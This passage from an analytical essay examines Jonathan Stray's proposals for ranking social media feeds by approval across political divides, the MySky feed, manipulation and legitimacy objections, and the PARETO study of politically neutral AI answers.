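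These results probably describe only two of the five algorithms, although the paper presents them as results for all five. They match the separate figures for the two Jigsaw-based algorithms almost exactly, whereas a simple average of the five gives an increase of only about 0.13 minutes on X. This may be because the statistical model compares people who, on the same calendar day, are the same number of days from their start date, and for most participants only those two algorithms shared the control group's start date.

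Even so, four of the five algorithms increased time on X, two of them significantly. Stray concludes that we can't assume platforms have already found the best trade-off between business and the public good. The X results support this conclusion, though Stray doesn't know why the platforms differed.

The same four algorithms reduced time spent on Facebook, so Facebook would have more reason to hesitate. The paper's title is therefore too generous in claiming "without sacrificing engagement" as a general result. Some people may also have switched from their computer to their phone, where the extension couldn't track them.

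Diverse Approval, the algorithm closest to Stray's proposal, had the opposite pattern. It made no significant difference on Facebook or Reddit, but on X it cut time spent by about 17% and likes, shares and other actions by about a quarter. For now, that gives it the weakest commercial case on X. Replacing posts can't fully explain the drop, since Challenging Stereotypes also replaced posts and increased time on X. But Challenging Stereotypes chose some of its posts to suit each user, which may have helped.

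A worse user experience could also discourage platforms from adopting such ranking. Stray notes that the team had little chance to test the algorithms with users and improve them first, so a platform might reduce this problem with more testing.

### GreenEarth and MySky

Stray and other members of the team have since started to build such a system. Their open-source project, GreenEarth, runs a feed on Bluesky, where users can choose feeds made by outside developers. In *GreenEarth is now MySky*, Stray (2026) announced in August that the feed had been renamed MySky because most people had thought GreenEarth was about climate change. The feed had over 60,000 daily active users. The research project, based at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University, is still called GreenEarth.

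By default, MySky gives equal weight to predicted engagement and to how constructive a post is, and users can change the balance. The constructiveness score builds on Jigsaw's classifiers, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). It rewards qualities such as reasoning and respect, and gives less weight to posts with scapegoating, moral outrage or toxicity. It is similar to Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which did better in the experiment than Diverse Approval. Stray's own feed doesn't yet rank by approval across divides, because looking at who responds positively to a post is only a longer-term idea. MySky may need new classifiers soon, because Perspective API is about to close.

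MySky could still help answer some of the open questions. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that platforms like Bluesky let independent researchers change live recommendation systems directly. Such experiments could include phones, which a browser extension can't reach.

Political divides are hard to study on Bluesky, though. Lagidze (2026), in *Bluesky lost half its active users*, cites estimates that the app fell from 22.1 million monthly users at the end of 2024 to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, and notes that its users rarely seem to disagree. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, describe plans to bring MySky to other platforms to reach more diverse communities.

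In October, Stray invited other platforms to copy MySky (*MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, 2026). Adoption by a large platform would be a much better test of Stray's argument about incentives, because politicians and publishers have little reason to write for MySky while it is an optional feed with a small share of the audience.

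## Objections about manipulation, legitimacy and viewpoint neutrality

Stray's argument about incentives also creates a problem for the proposal. Reach brings money and votes, so if a large platform ranked its main feed by approval across political divides, people would have a reason to fake that approval. Critics also ask who gets to decide what better conflict looks like, and whether such a feed would treat all viewpoints fairly.

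### Manipulation

Community Notes and Polis infer people's viewpoints from how they rate things. A fake account, or a real person working with others, could therefore pass as a member of the other side and make a one-sided message look like common ground. A group on one side can also block an item by withholding approval, since an item needs approval from both sides.

One reply is that the surest way to win approval from both sides is to write something both sides like, so people who try to game the system will do what it was designed to encourage. This argument holds only if the approval comes from people who actually like the post.

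Recent research suggests that both risks are serious. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) used X's historical data to show that coordinated users could create false agreement on some lower-quality notes. The paper examines only the core of the algorithm, and X has other defenses against abuse and coordinated rating. The researchers have also added protections to X's live system.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings and found that a small minority of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Community Notes filters out raters who often disagree with the results. This filter worked well in the simulations when there were few bad raters, but because bad raters also influence the results, it failed once there were enough of them. Simulations like these can't show how often anyone exploits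 this weakness.

Strategic blocking is hard to detect because it can produce the same ratings as honest disapproval. One party's supporters may reject a note because it is unfair, in which case it should stay hidden, or because it is accurate and embarrassing, in which case it should appear.

Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of the notes that users submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Meta's share was about 6%. Many of the unpublished notes were probably not worth publishing, but they also cite a study of misleading posts on X that had accurate notes, and in 74% of those cases users never saw the note.

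Many helpful notes can go unpublished without any manipulation. In simulations with a realistic number of ratings per note, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished even when every rater was honest. In a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note, the figure was 1.3%, which suggests that a shortage of ratings is a large part of the problem.

Platforms could publish more notes by lowering their standards, but that would also make false agreement easier to produce. Requiring more ratings would make manipulation harder but delay notes even further. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) suggests that Community Notes may already need too many votes to limit the early spread of misinformation.

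In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard for AI answers that gives a voice to positions many people hold. He concedes that an adversary could attack it by making a position look much more widely held than it is. Fake accounts could cause the same problem on a social media platform if they made a fringe group look like one of the main sides.

People would have more reason to manipulate a main feed than notes. Stray's field experiment avoided fake votes by using a language model to predict approval, but people could learn to write posts that the model scores highly. Engagement-based ranking is also vulnerable to fake accounts, and these studies don't compare how easily each system can be manipulated. Faking approval from two opposing groups should be harder than faking clicks, but a platform would need to test this before relying on it.

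### Legitimacy

Even if nobody could cheat the system, someone would have to decide which divides count. Left against right is the obvious choice in the United States, but Andreou and Sirivianos found that Community Notes users also divide over trust in institutions. Someone would also have to decide what makes a conflict better. A protest movement may want more confrontation, while the people it criticizes would prefer a calmer tone.

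In the 2021 interview, Hendrix asked Stray how he would answer a critic who accused him of wanting an "algorithmic nanny state". Stray replied that people's freedom to read and post what they want is important, but so is a working democracy, and we have to balance the two. He gives the same answer to people who want much tighter controls on speech. His answer is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who should do the balancing.

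In a later paper, *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri agree with Ovadya and Thorburn that platforms shouldn't judge which side of a conflict is right. They recommend a public process for writing platform design guidelines, including measures of conflict that would help outsiders hold companies to account. Society, rather than the company, could then judge whether a conflict had become more constructive.

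This would be better than letting companies set private targets, but people would still disagree about the measures. If hostility between parties falls while support for violence rises, as in the case Ovadya and Thorburn mention, someone has to decide which matters more. The sides in a bitter conflict may not accept any common measure, especially if one of them controls the government.

Ovadya responds to the legitimacy objection by arguing that platforms have no neutral option, because every ranking rewards something. He calls neutrality "a mirage" and thinks even the most neutral feed would probably need some bridging to offset people's attraction to divisive material. He also answers the argument that engagement-based ranking is legitimate because it gives people what they want, pointing out that most people don't want to be addicted or to see democracy erode.

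This is a good answer to anyone who treats engagement-based ranking as the neutral starting point. It doesn't show that bridging is legitimate, though, since a company could defend any ranking the same way. Ovadya relies on citizens' assemblies for legitimacy. He doesn't fully trust companies, which have profits and political allies to protect, or politicians, who could use ranking to stay in power. An assembly would hear from experts and interested groups before deciding, and Ovadya accepts that it might reject bridging.

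It is less clear who should sit in an assembly for a global platform, or whether people in one country should help decide how it ranks posts about another country's civil war. Ovadya also thinks platforms shouldn't wait for an assembly's approval before introducing bridging, because waiting favors the status quo. That would let companies first choose which divides to bridge and which measures to use.

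Peng and Grimmelmann argue more modestly that bridging gives platforms less discretion to pick sides. A platform sets up the algorithm without reference to any particular dispute, so it has fewer chances to favor one side case by case. They contrast this with the Fairness Doctrine, a former US rule that required broadcasters to cover differing views on public issues. It was nearly impossible to enforce because so much depended on subjective judgment.

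Peng and Grimmelmann were writing about replies to misinformation, but the argument also applies to feeds. It has limits, because a company still makes political choices when it designs the algorithm, such as which divides to represent in the model.

### Mainstream views and disputed subjects

A feed that rewards broad approval may favor opinions that are already popular. Many causes that most people now support were once divisive, and posts promoting them would probably have ranked badly at the time. Ovadya acknowledges that heavy-handed bridging could hamper necessary activism. Left and right may also share a prejudice against some other group, and posts expressing it could then rank well.

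Stray's field experiment doesn't remove this worry, because its Diverse Approval feed relied heavily on established voices such as news outlets and elected officials.

Disputed subjects could also disappear from view. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (2024), Milli, Thorburn and colleagues used data on 70 million URLs shared on Facebook. They found that a simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the top-ranked websites but also push down links about controversial topics.

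Suppose 80% of each party approves of a recipe, while 45% of each approves of the best article on abortion. The article may be unusually fair, but it still ranks below the recipe and almost everything else that isn't about politics.

Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to account for topics. A platform could compare articles about abortion only with each other, then reserve some of the feed for the subject. The 45% article would then rank above a more partisan one that gets 85% from one party and 10% from the other. This seems like a good way to keep subjects from being buried, but someone still has to define the topics and decide how much space each gets. It also doesn't help an unpopular position within a topic.

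Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, add "balancing" to bridging. Their proposed platform would promote what communities have in common and give each relevant community a fair share of attention. They base this partly on the principles that the Hutchins Commission set out for the American press in 1947. In their summary, news is what a diverse society can agree on, and opinion that divides society should get balanced representation. Balancing would give unpopular views a place in the feed if the people who hold them count as a relevant community.

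### Maximum equal approval

Stray has extended the idea of approval across divides to AI systems that answer political questions. In 2025, he proposed that an AI system should by default give the answer with maximum equal approval, meaning the highest level of approval that is equal across opposing sides.

Stray counts people as approving of an answer if they say it fairly represents their view, possibly among others, even if it isn't the answer they wanted. He compares this to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, which aims for articles that all the main participants in a dispute can accept as accurate accounts of their positions.

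Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give a formal version. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the approval that answer $y$ receives from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain form the set $P$, known as the Pareto frontier. The second step is to choose the one with the smallest gap between the sides:

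$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Suppose there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Gap | On the frontier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

The third answer is perfectly even, but both sides prefer the second, so the rule eliminates the third. The second then wins because it is much more even than the first. Without the elimination step, the rule could select an answer that both sides hated equally.

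With only a few answers to choose from, the rule can still give odd results. It would pick an answer with scores of 0.57 and 0.59 over one with 0.90 and 0.58, which lowers one side's score by 0.33 to raise the other's by 0.01. Choosing the answer with the higher minimum score would avoid this. In theory, the two methods agree if there are enough slightly different answers. Stray and colleagues found that they gave similar results in their data.

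Stray compares the standard to "multi-partiality", a practice of professional mediators. A multi-partial mediator favors everyone equally, rather than favoring nobody as an impartial one does. The mediator takes each side's account seriously but doesn't have to think both sides are equally right. Stray bases the standard on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, not on the merits of the views.

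Stray wants people to hear the best arguments from each side, in a form that each side considers fair. He doesn't want to stop AI systems from changing people's minds, because a system that never persuaded anyone would have to hide good arguments, or even lie.

#### Which groups count

The standard can be applied only after someone has decided which groups to include. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or perhaps those that have consequences for many people, but he thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. He calls choosing the groups perhaps the most challenging part of the principle.

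In their 2026 paper, Stray and colleagues suggest a method that finds the sides from public opinion. If an answer can represent $k$ sides, the method guarantees representation to any group with similar views that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population, or a quarter if there are four sides. To guarantee representation to a group of 10%, an answer would have to represent ten sides, far more than Stray considers practical.

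The groups that most need protection may be too small to count as a side, which weakens the claim that equal approval favors minorities. A small group that does count is protected, because its approval matters as much as the majority's.

Stray and colleagues also respond to the criticism that equal treatment preserves existing inequalities of power. They argue that less powerful groups are often minorities, which benefit from equal weight, that favoring one side would drive the other to different sources, and that people often disagree about who has more power. They accept that equal approval may not always be the right measure. The second reply seems strongest to me, because an answer can't help people understand each other if only one side trusts the source.

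### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 20 divisive US issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some politically charged, and collected answers from five AI models. They also had GPT 5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced one that had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model wrote it. The resulting dataset is called PARETO.

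On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and the next best type on only 15%. The average scores for GPT's answers show why:

| GPT's answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
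| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People's approval fell surprisingly little when they read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. This matters commercially because a neutral system won't help much if everyone prefers one that agrees with them. But the drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disapproving of any answer that included the other side.

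A score of 0.60 means mild approval on average, not that 60% of people approved. The researchers converted a five-point scale to numbers, with 0.5 as the midpoint and 0.75 for "agree". They compared only eight types of answer, so better ones may exist.

The results are good evidence that people who disagree about an issue can still broadly accept the same answer, but not that the answer is neutral in any deeper sense. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that true neutrality can't exist because a moderate view is still a political position, staying silent helps the stronger side, and even the ideal of neutrality favors values such as tolerance and civility. They also point out that AI models inherit biases from their training data.

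Fisher and colleagues disagree with Stray less than it first appears. Both hold that AI systems can't be free of values, and Fisher and colleagues think neutrality is still worth approximating, for example by presenting all reasonable viewpoints. But Stray's standard faces two problems they raise. One is "both-sidesism", where an answer gives weak and strong positions equal standing. The other is that people disagree about which viewpoints are reasonable.

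An answer can also win approval from both sides and still be inaccurate. Stray and colleagues expect their standard to encourage accuracy, because people will object when an answer leaves out evidence for their side or includes misleading arguments for the other. That is plausible when at least one side knows the facts and cares about them, but the standard offers no protection against a mistake that both sides share. The study deliberately focused on questions of values, so it didn't test whether the standard encourages accuracy, and Stray and colleagues leave that to future work.

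### Why feeds are different

These results may not carry over to social media. A chatbot can write a new answer that presents both sides' arguments, but a feed can only select from existing posts, and most political posts argue for one side. A feed could be balanced overall by showing good posts from each side, but individual posts might still get little approval from opponents.

A chatbot also responds to a subject the user has chosen. If someone asks about abortion, every possible answer is about abortion, so a recipe can't be ranked above them. Ranking a feed also affects which subjects users see, so it can push controversial ones far down the feed.

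Participants in the PARETO study had little reason to rate strategically, because their ratings didn't affect what anyone else saw. They also didn't know who had written the answers. On social media, people often know the author and may react to the person more than the argument, so a politician could get very little approval for a statement that might be widely approved if an unnamed chatbot had written it.
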